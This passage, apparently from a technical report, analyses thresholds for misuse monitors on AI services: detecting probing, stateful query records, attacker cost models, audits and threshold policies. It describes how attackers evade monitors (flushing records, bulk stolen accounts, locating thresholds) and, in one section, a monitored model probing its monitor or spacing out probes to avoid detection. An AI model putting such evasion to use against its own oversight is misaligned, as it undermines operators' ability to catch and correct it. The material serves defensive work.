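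Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, tried the closeness test on attackers trying to copy a decision tree, a classifier that sorts items through a series of simple questions. They drew a margin around each boundary in the tree and calculated the average share of queries that fell inside it. They set the metadetector's threshold at 0.3 because the average for honest users never exceeded 0.2 in any of five datasets. Attackers copied every tree completely without the metadetector, but got between 9% and 20% of each tree when the service blocked them as soon as it detected the attack.

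Cover queries made the test less reliable. Attackers who sent 40 random queries for every real one copied the smallest tree completely, but less than half of each of the other four. Attackers who already had half of the training data could write more convincing cover queries, and they copied all five trees. They still had to send 41 times as many queries, which would be very expensive on a service that charges per query.

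### Queries that lie on a line

*Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues) develops the more specific test. Its null hypothesis is that a batch of queries comes from honest users, whose queries are independent of one another. The alternative is that some of the queries lie, apart from small random errors, on a line between an item the detector flags and one it doesn't. The test compares how well the best-fitting version of each hypothesis explains the batch. Like a monitor with a false positive budget, it limits the chance of flagging an honest batch and misses as few attacks as it can within that limit.

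Any two points lie on a line, but a third almost never falls on that line by chance when the items have thousands of features. In simulations with 20,000 features, three queries were enough to keep the chance of a false alarm near 1 in 10²⁰ and of a miss near 1 in 10⁵⁰.

The exact test becomes impractical when attackers mix the aligned queries with ordinary ones, because the metadetector has to check every possible subset. Tondi and colleagues calculated that this would take more than 892 years for a batch of 50 queries at a million calculations a second. Their shortcut relies on the fact that when three queries lie on a line, one is almost a mixture of the other two, so it adds hardly any variation of its own. The metadetector measures the smallest amount the batch varies in any direction, which is the smallest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix, and flags the batch if this is close to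 zero. In a simulation with 400 features, the shortcut could find three aligned queries among 297 ordinary ones.

The shortcut separated honest and attacked batches less well on real photographs, which don't follow the simulation's bell curves. The researchers used small pieces of 1,338 photographs, partly to make errors frequent enough to study, and mixed four aligned queries with four ordinary ones. They measured the difference between the metadetector's results for honest and attacked batches on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap). The shortcut scored only 0.15 on the smallest pieces and 0.26 on the largest.

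The line test probably has little direct use for a monitor that scores free text, because someone who rewords a request can't place it at a chosen point between two others. Checking whether the requests resemble one another is more practical.

### Comparing new queries with old ones

A *stateful defense* keeps a record of earlier queries and compares each new query with them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the usual parts: the classifier to protect, a way to measure similarity, a store of past queries, and a threshold. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the service refuses the new one or closes the account.

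*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an early detector of probing for image classifiers. It summarizes each image as 256 numbers, measures its average distance from the 50 most similar images the same user has sent, and flags the image if that distance is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. Attackers could still succeed, but the most effective attack they found triggered an average of 97 detections per success, and a standard one triggered 288. If every detection closes an account, the attacker needs that many accounts, on average, for each success.

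This protection disappears if accounts are free. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that Chen and colleagues' defense flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries because it cleared its record after each detection. Between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded if the attacker carried on. *Blacklight*'s own defense compares each new image with earlier images from all users and refuses it if it is too similar. It detected every attack tested, and it caught four of the five kinds within an average of seven queries. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, and the defense flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images.

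One defense refuses queries rather than closing accounts, because a user flagged by mistake then loses only one answer. It also deletes its stored data once a day to save space. An attacker could wait for the deletion after every refusal, but even the fastest attack would then take about three years.

Similar methods work outside image recognition. *MalProtect* (2023) describes a stateful defense for malware detectors. The defense detected attacks after two to seven queries, and at most about 18% of them got past it, compared with more than 60% in most tests of earlier stateful defenses.

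In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used adaptive attacks to raise the success rate against four stateful defenses from nearly 0% to almost 100%. Later versions therefore look at more than the similarity of two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) judges whole groups of related queries, partly because two harmless ones can be similar by accident. Another version examines how each query differs from the previous one, and a third uses an image model retrained to recognize disguised copies. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues found that all three still had weaknesses, and that combining them with random changes to the inputs cut attackers' success by up to 26.5%. They also note that the third version's developers had not reported how often it raises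 false alarms.

Storage is cheap. Li and colleagues needed about 2 gigabytes for a million queries. The retrained image model needs about 95 gigabytes for a million users with 100 queries each, or roughly a kilobyte per query. At that size, the invented service could keep a year of requests in about 350 gigabytes, for less than $10 a month at the storage price Chen and colleagues quote. They also warn that keeping users' queries longer than necessary could create privacy risks.

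False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem for text than for images, because strangers rarely submit nearly identical photographs, while thousands of people may ask the same question after a news event. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of requests that the service has already refused. At a threshold of 3.15, the invented service would then compare each new request with about 900 refused requests from the same day instead of a million requests, so coincidental matches would be much rarer.

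### What a search costs

The attacker's expected cost for a search is

queries × price per query + flags × chance that a flag closes the account × cost of a new account

Chen and colleagues' most effective attack took about 13,400 queries, which would cost $20 at $1.50 per thousand, the price of a commercial image service at the time. Replacing the 97 lost accounts at $10 each would add $970. But an attacker who knew which queries would trigger a detection could keep a single account by sending enough ordinary queries to push the old ones out of the record. If the service stores each user's last 10,000 queries, doing this throughout the attack would cost about $1,500. That is cheaper than replacing accounts once a new account costs more than about $15, so raising the price of accounts further doesn't help the operator. Storing ten times as many queries would raise that limit to about $150.

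The testers' single success against Anthropic's final system took 198,000 attempts and at least 9,900 refusals. Suppose a search against an AI service involves the same numbers of attempts and refusals, each attempt costs one cent, and one flag in ten closes the account. If the scores of these attempts vary as they do in the invented service, lowering the threshold from 3.15 to 2.58 would raise the number of flags to about 28,000. The table assumes the number of attempts stays the same.

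| Cost of a new account | Search cost at a threshold of 3.15 | Search cost at a threshold of 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $0.50 | $2,500 | $3,400 |
| $20 | $22,000 | $58,000 |
| $200 | $200,000 | $562,000 |

If accounts cost $20, the lower threshold makes the search almost three times as expensive. The operator could achieve the same by raising the cost of a new account to about $57, which would cause no extra false alarms. The lower threshold causes 4,190 more false alarms a day and closes about 419 more harmless accounts. Closing accounts is therefore better against people who have to search, but lowering the threshold does more against people who never search, because it catches some of them on their first attempt.

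Closing the account after every flag, instead of one in ten, would also raise the cost of the search to $200,000. But at a threshold of 3.15, it would close 813 harmless accounts a day instead of 81. Even 81 a day is about 30,000 a year, so a single flag is usually too little evidence to close an account. Requiring a flag from the metadetector too is safer.

Chen and colleagues suggest making accounts harder to replace by linking each one to a valid credit card or phone number, or by charging a fee. Checking official identity documents would make replacement harder still, but it would inconvenience every new user and exclude some honest people who lack the documents or don't want to share them. An operator can avoid most of these problems by asking for identification only when the metadetector flags an account or when someone wants help with a dangerous subject.

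Rate limits slow the attacker down. If each account can make 100 requests a day, 198,000 attempts take more than five years with one account, but only 20 days with 100 accounts. A limit on refusals restricts honest users much less. Suppose the service suspends an account for the rest of the day after its third refusal. In the invented service, this would suspend about one ordinary user a month, while an attacker with one account would need nine years to accumulate 9,900 refusals. This limit does little against a short search, since an attacker who can find the threshold with five refusals would need only two days.

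### Cheap accounts and shared results

All these figures depend on what a new account costs the attacker, which may be much less than it costs an honest customer. Someone who buys stolen accounts in bulk for 50 cents each would pay $2,500 for the search in the table, only $500 more than if the operator never closed an account. With 100 accounts, they would also finish 100 times sooner under any per-account limit. The operator could compare requests across accounts, as Li and colleagues did, or treat accounts that share a payment card or network address as one.

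Probing is harder to counter when attackers share the results. If one person runs the search in the table and 1,000 people use the result, the search costs only $200 per user, even at $200 per account. The other 999 don't have to probe, so a metadetector has no probing to detect in their queries. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their defense, which can't detect an attack that someone prepared without querying the service.

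A shared record can still help after the method spreads, because many unrelated accounts will start sending similar requests. Once reviewers identify one of these requests, the operator can search the record for the rest and retrain the monitor on them. Closing the accounts would stop those users for a while, but the method would still work for anyone with a new account until the monitor is retrained.

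### The metadetector's own mistakes

A metadetector has a threshold too, and attackers can probe it by watching which accounts the operator closes. Chen and colleagues estimate that each closure could reveal about 5.6 bits of information about their defense. If the operator waits to close an account until its query count reaches the next power of two, the closure reveals at most 4.4 bits. But the attacker can then make more queries before losing each account, and might need only half as many accounts.

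Some harmless users are also much more likely than others to trigger the metadetector. Suppose 50 of the invented service's users are security researchers whose questions have an average score of 2 instead of 0, and five users are attackers searching for the threshold. If the operator flags accounts with three close scores in a day, the result is:

| Users | Accounts | Chance of a flag | Accounts flagged a day |
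|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 49,945 | 0.006% | 3 |
| Security researchers | 50 | 82% | 41 |
| Attackers who are searching | 5 | 95% | 5 |

Only about one in ten flagged accounts belongs to an attacker. The earlier examples assumed that closing an attacker's account prevents about as much harm as closing a harmless one causes, so closing all 49 flagged accounts would do almost nine times as much harm as it prevented. Raising the limit to seven close scores cuts the number of flagged researchers to about five, but the metadetector then catches only one of the five attackers.

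Checking for similar requests would clear many of the researchers, since their questions presumably cover different topics, but it could flag legitimate users who rephrase a refused question. A nurse who asks about an overdose in four ways produces the series of near-duplicates that *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* describes as a strong sign of an attack. The first response should therefore be mild, such as an offer to have a person review the question. Reviewers could read the recent requests from all 49 accounts in a few hours and close only the accounts that were clearly searching for the threshold.

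Appeals miss some of the people who lose accounts by mistake, because people who can easily open another account have little reason to appeal.

The operator could also offer *trusted access*, in which researchers prove who they are and why they need help, and the service then applies a higher threshold to them. At a threshold of 3.15, the monitor flags about 12.5% of the researchers' questions, and the three-refusal limit would suspend nearly half of the researchers on any given day. A threshold of 4 would cut the share of flagged questions to 2.3%.

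But an attacker who obtained trusted access would face the higher threshold, which catches only 50% of plain attacks instead of 80%. If a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker, deterrence requires a loss of at least 10 when caught, compared with 2.5 at the lower threshold. Losing a verified account might be that serious for a researcher whose employer would hear about it. Someone using a stolen account would lose much less, so the operator needs to check for stolen accounts as well as verify identities.

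### When the adversary is the monitored model

Most of these penalties have no equivalent for a model, which has no account to lose. In the search-cost formula, the price per query and the cost of a new account are zero for the model, although its operator still pays for the compute.

Limits on attempts still work, because they don't depend on the model having anything to lose. An operator can halt a session after the third blocked action and call a person. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, a session of 200 actions has about a 0.1% chance of reaching three wrongful blocks. The real figure would be higher, because an agent that needs a harmless command to finish its task will probably try it again. The metadetector should also ignore ordinary retries, since programming agents routinely edit and rerun commands after errors. Repeated attempts at something the monitor has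 blocked are better evidence of probing.

Unlike users of a public service, a model can't hide its probing by opening new accounts, so the operator can compare blocked actions across every session it runs. If the model gets past the monitor in one session, the operator can search the others for the same actions.

A developer could also penalize the model during training whenever the metadetector detects probing. This is the closest equivalent to a fine. But like training against the monitor itself, it may only teach the model to avoid detection, for example by spacing out its probes.

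## Testing and revising a threshold in use

All of these policies depend on how many attacks the monitor catches. An ROC curve measured on a fixed collection of attacks overstates that number if attackers now rewrite their requests, especially if the operator built the monitor from similar attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated intrusion detection at a large cloud provider. One complete system found 61% of attacks in the main test, but only 17% of attacks of types that had not been used to tune it.

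### The same probe against rewritten attacks

Kramár and colleagues measured how rewriting attacks affected the activation probe they selected for Gemini. They had another Gemini model disguise a set of short attacks and an automated grader check that the answers were still harmful. The table compares the probe with a version tuned to raise fewer false alarms and with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor.

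| Monitor | Ordinary prompts flagged | Ordinary short attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Same design, fewer false alarms | 0.2% | 16.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 20.7% |

At one threshold, rewriting the attacks made the selected probe's miss rate five times as high. The probe and Flash both missed 8.6% of the ordinary attacks, so testing on those would not have shown that Flash does much better on rewritten ones. Testing with well-known disguises would have been even more misleading, because the probe missed only 2.4% of those.

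Rewriting attacks also changes which threshold is best. The selected probe catches more attacks than the alternative version but raises more false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. On ordinary attacks, the selected probe is the better choice only if a miss is at least as bad as about 600 false alarms. On rewritten attacks, that figure drops to about 180. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 300 false alarms would therefore choose the alternative after testing on ordinary attacks, but the selected probe after testing on rewritten ones.

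The comparison doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve. The rewriting model had one try at each request and no feedback from this probe. Feedback might have helped it, but in a separate trial on 100 requests, an attacking model that was told after each of ten rounds whether it had got past the monitor did no better than ten independent first tries. The comparison also put no accounts at risk, so it can't be used to estimate search cost.

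The 42.5% miss rate on rewritten requests also doesn't show how many real attackers would rewrite their requests. If three in ten did, the selected probe's overall miss rate would be about 19%. The 42.5% figure is based on 431 rewritten requests, so it has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

### Letting testers adapt

A better test measures how much work it takes to beat the monitor. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe one that follows the step-by-step plan in UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

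The operator starts by writing down what attackers know about the monitor, how many requests they can send, how much money they have, and what happens when the monitor flags them. Testers should work under conditions at least as favorable. Real attackers may still put in far more effort than any paid team. To compensate, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's plans, suggests telling testers exactly how the safeguards work or loosening the thresholds.

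Penalties are awkward to test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to their total. A separate team measures that time. If a tester triggers 30 flags, one flag in ten would close an account, and a new account takes two hours to set up, the developer adds six hours.

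Testers then try whatever they like within those limits. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer) and plots how many of each tester's requests have been fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer can train the monitor on the testers' attempts only as it would on real attacks, because otherwise the monitor may become good at catching these particular people.

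To compare thresholds, the operator needs a separate group of testers for each one. Running the test once at 3.15 and counting how many successful requests a threshold of 2.58 would have flagged is another test on fixed attacks. It exaggerates the benefit of the lower threshold because the testers had no chance to adapt to it. The operator should choose the thresholds before the test starts and measure false positives at each one on real traffic from the same weeks.

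Suppose the median tester of the invented service needs 20 hours to get a useful set of answers at a threshold of 3.15, and 26 hours at 2.58. The operator can then consider whether the extra six hours would deter enough attackers to justify 4,190 more false alarms a day. Against a strong monitor, testers may succeed too rarely to allow this comparison, as Anthropic's testers did. The operator can get more data by counting partial successes, or by testing at several loosened thresholds and looking at the trend.

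AI control researchers run similar tests in which they assume the monitored model itself is hostile and treat it as the attacker.

### Auditing what the monitor let through

To find out how many real attacks a monitor is missing, somebody has to read exchanges it didn't flag, because neither testers nor the flags can show this. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the work of transaction agents and recognized only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. When such a checker finds no problems, the true defect rate is still unknown. Likewise, if a monitor has caught nobody for months, it may have deterred every attacker, or they may all have learned to evade it.

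At a threshold of 3.15, reviewers who read 1,000 of the invented service's unflagged exchanges at random every day would find a missed attack about once every 50 days. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a formula for the size of random sample needed to estimate a detection rate d:

labels needed = d(1 − d) / (w² × base rate)

where w is the standard error the operator will accept. With a detection rate of 80%, a standard error of 5 percentage points and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the operator would need 640,000 labels.

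Missed attacks are much more common just below the threshold:

| Score | Exchanges a day | Missed attacks a day | Labels needed to find one, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 to 3.15 | 3,220 | 10.9 | 295 |
| 2.15 to 2.65 | 11,760 | 5.6 | 2,100 |
| Below 2.15 | 984,100 | 3.2 | 306,000 |
| All unflagged | 999,100 | 19.8 | 50,000 |

The operator might spend 600 of the 1,000 daily labels on the top band, 300 on the middle one and 100 on the rest. This split would find about 15 missed attacks a week instead of one every seven weeks. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, the operator counts each one found as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Each one found in the top band therefore represents about five missed attacks, and each one in the middle band represents 39.

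Pinterest runs a similar audit every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). An item's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from another model, with a small constant added to the score so that any item can be chosen. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. But relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, weighting items by the fourth power of the score made the margin of error almost three times as wide as using the score itself.

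The invented service's audit has a serious gap among low-scoring exchanges. If reviewers label 3,000 of these exchanges in a month and find no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident only that they contain fewer than about 980 attacks a day. That is almost ten times as many as the whole service is assumed to receive. The audit is good at finding attacks that scored just below the threshold, but it would probably miss attacks disguised well enough to score 1.

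To find disguised attacks, the operator has to choose exchanges for review by something other than the monitor's own score, such as a second monitor's score or resemblance to an attack that testers found. Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates the sampling as labels come in, so after reviewers find one attack, it can select similar exchanges for them to check. Outside reports also help. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

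Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly call 0.1% of harmless exchanges harmful, a uniform audit would produce about 50 false finds for every real one. In the top band, the same error rate would produce about three false finds for every eleven real ones. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

where f is the share of harmless items that reviewers call harmful, and r is the share of harmful items that they recognize. In the uniform audit, the measured share would be about 0.102% and f would be 0.1%, so a tiny error in f would ruin the estimate. The operator also has to measure f on the same kind of exchanges as the audit, because exchanges near the threshold are probably harder to judge.

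### Scores just under the threshold

A cheaper check, which needs no reviewers, is to count the scores just below the threshold. If attackers know the threshold and can control their scores, there should be more scores there than expected, just as Spanish companies bunch below the tax office's revenue limit. The operator estimates the expected number from scores farther from the threshold on both sides.

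The invented service normally gets about 780 scores a day between 2.95 and 3.15, and chance alone moves this count up or down by about 28. If 20 attackers a day adapted and scored in that range, nobody would notice from one day's count. Over 30 days they would add about 600 scores, nearly four times the normal variation over that period, but a 3% drift in harmless traffic would look the same.

Checking one subject at a time reveals a pile-up sooner. If a twentieth of the scores in that range concern the subject the attackers want, the normal count is 39, and 20 extra would be noticeable on the first day. The operator can also confirm that attackers are the cause the next time the threshold moves, because a pile-up they caused should move with it.

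This check works only against attackers who can control their scores precisely. If 20 attackers aim at 2.25 and their actual scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, only about one a day lands between 2.95 and 3.15. Attackers may therefore be adapting even if the curve is smooth.

### Who gets the false alarms

An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. The 50 security researchers in the earlier example send 1,000 requests a day, and a threshold of 3.15 flags about 125 of them, but this raises the whole service's false positive rate only from 0.08% to about 0.09%. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe also flagged some kinds of traffic more than others, including 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 1.2% of very long ones, and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

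The operator doesn't need a separate audit for every group. Pinterest draws one sample a day and records where and to whom each item appeared, so staff can calculate rates by country or by part of the site afterwards. An AI service could do the same by subject, language and type of customer, though the estimates for small groups will be rough.

### Tolerance bands

These measurements all vary from week to week, so the operator should decide in advance how large a change will trigger a review. A sensible trigger is the smallest change that the data can reliably show, since a smaller one would lead staff to investigate noise and a larger one would miss real changes. The table gives this size for the invented service, comparing one week with the next, with a 5% chance of a false alert and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size.

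| Measurement | Normal weekly count | Smallest reliable change |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 6,250 | 5% |
| Attacks caught | 560 | 17% |
| Missed attacks found by the audit | 15 | 100% |

The operator would notice within a week if caught attacks fell from 80 a day to about 66, but misses found in the audit would have to double before the operator noticed a change in that time. Pooling four weeks of audits lowers the smallest detectable increase in misses from 100% to about 50%. These are best cases, because they assume that the counts otherwise vary only by chance. Dobi and colleagues recommend checking such limits against past fluctuations.

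Pinterest alerts a staff member when its estimate shifts by more than a set limit in a week. Before accepting the shift as real, the team relabels the same items and asks experts to check the ones that affected the estimate most. An AI operator should do this too, because a change in the reviewers' instructions can easily look like a wave of attacks.

When the change is real, where it appears can help the operator choose a response. If misses have increased just below the threshold, the operator may want to consider lowering it. If they have increased far below it, the monitor needs retraining, because a threshold low enough to catch them would cause too many false alarms. If false alarms have increased in only one group, the operator can retrain the monitor on that group's requests or offer the group trusted access, without changing the threshold for everyone else.

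Traffic growth can also make a threshold obsolete, even if behavior doesn't change. When Canale's simulated company grew tenfold and its analysts could still tolerate only ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks they found fell by half. The drop would be larger for the invented service, whose reviewers see 64 of 100 attacks with 200 reviews a day. If harmless traffic and attacks both increased tenfold, a threshold that used the same 200 reviews would catch only about 20% of attacks.

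### How often to move the threshold

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the effect of updating depends on which side adapts faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write e-mails to get past it. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their e-mails once a week, the spammers have to plan for the filter that will exist after it has reacted to them. In logistic regression, a common type of model, both sides prefer the arrangement with frequent retraining.

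An AI operator is unlikely to stay ahead of attackers by moving the threshold, because those who can control their scores may find the new value in ten attempts. Retraining the monitor quickly is more useful, because once it can detect a disguise, attackers have to find another, which can take much longer.

Recalculating the threshold automatically also lets attackers influence it. They can hold back for a few weeks until the expected-cost rule raises the threshold, then return with stronger requests.

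Each change to the threshold also gives attackers information. An attacker can keep a few requests with known results and resend them every day. When one that used to pass is flagged, the attacker learns that the threshold has fallen and that the request's score lies between the old value and the new one. If this happens two days after a new disguise starts to circulate, the attacker can also guess that the operator has noticed the disguise.

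If the operator changes the threshold and retrains the monitor at the same time, these signals are harder to interpret because the scores change too. It is also harder to tell which change helped, so the operator should first test each one separately on stored traffic.

For most services, it is probably enough to review the threshold every few months and change it between reviews only when a measurement leaves its tolerance band and the threshold turns out to be the cause. Some problems need fixing before the next review. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct a dangerous weakness within a month, restricting access if necessary. A month was soon enough in their simulation because risk took three months to reach the limit after the safeguards failed completely, but it would be too slow if someone could do serious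 harm within a few days.

### A complete decision

The operator of the invented service now has to choose between a fixed threshold, a randomized one and a hidden one. Suppose 60 of the 100 daily attacks come from people who adapt and can set their scores exactly, and the other 40 are plain attacks. As before, an adaptive attacker gains 2.5 for each point of score, and a caught attacker loses 2. Each point of an adaptive attack's score still does as much harm as 25 false alarms, and each plain attack does as much harm as 100 false alarms.

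The best fixed threshold is 3.17. The randomized policy uses the earlier mix and draws a new threshold for each exchange, choosing 2.8 for 18% of exchanges and 3.6 for the rest. The hidden policy also uses 3.17 but keeps it secret. A typical adaptive attacker makes 50 requests and needs three of them to find the hidden threshold. On average, half of those three raise flags. Secrecy also leads some honest users to reword their questions badly, which the operator counts as equal to 100 false alarms a day.

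| Daily harm, in false alarms | Fixed | Randomized | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 762 | 595 | 762 |
| Missed plain attacks | 813 | 1,212 | 813 |
| Adapted attacks | 4,755 | 4,200 | 4,612 |
| Honest users' bad guesses | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | **6,330** | **6,007** | **6,287** |

Under these assumptions, randomizing is best by about 5%. Hiding the threshold makes almost no difference because the search is short. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

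| Changed assumption | Fixed | Randomized | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 20 attackers adapt | 3,970 | 4,420 | 4,020 |
| Flags cost adaptive attackers nothing | 6,330 | 7,210 | 6,430 |
| The search takes 25 requests instead of three | 6,330 | 6,010 | 5,240 |
| Actual scores vary around intended ones by 1 | 4,350 | 4,880 | 4,400 |

If attackers face no consequences for being flagged, the mix does worst because they can keep repeating a request. This is partly why Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds. Hiding the threshold becomes the best policy when finding it takes more than about nine of an attacker's 50 requests, but only if attackers don't share what they find. If one person posted the threshold online, the hidden policy's total would be 6,430, slightly worse than the fixed threshold's.

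The choice between the mix and the fixed threshold depends most on how precisely attackers can control their scores. The mix is better only while the standard deviation of actual scores around the intended ones is below about 0.2. The operator can measure this spread in the adaptive test by asking testers to write several requests of the same intensity and recording how much the scores vary. With free text, the spread is probably well above 0.2, so the operator should choose a fixed threshold of about 3.2. At that spread, hiding the threshold isn't worth much effort either. If scores cluster just under 3.2, that would be a good reason to reconsider randomizing, since it would mean that attackers have more control than the testers did.
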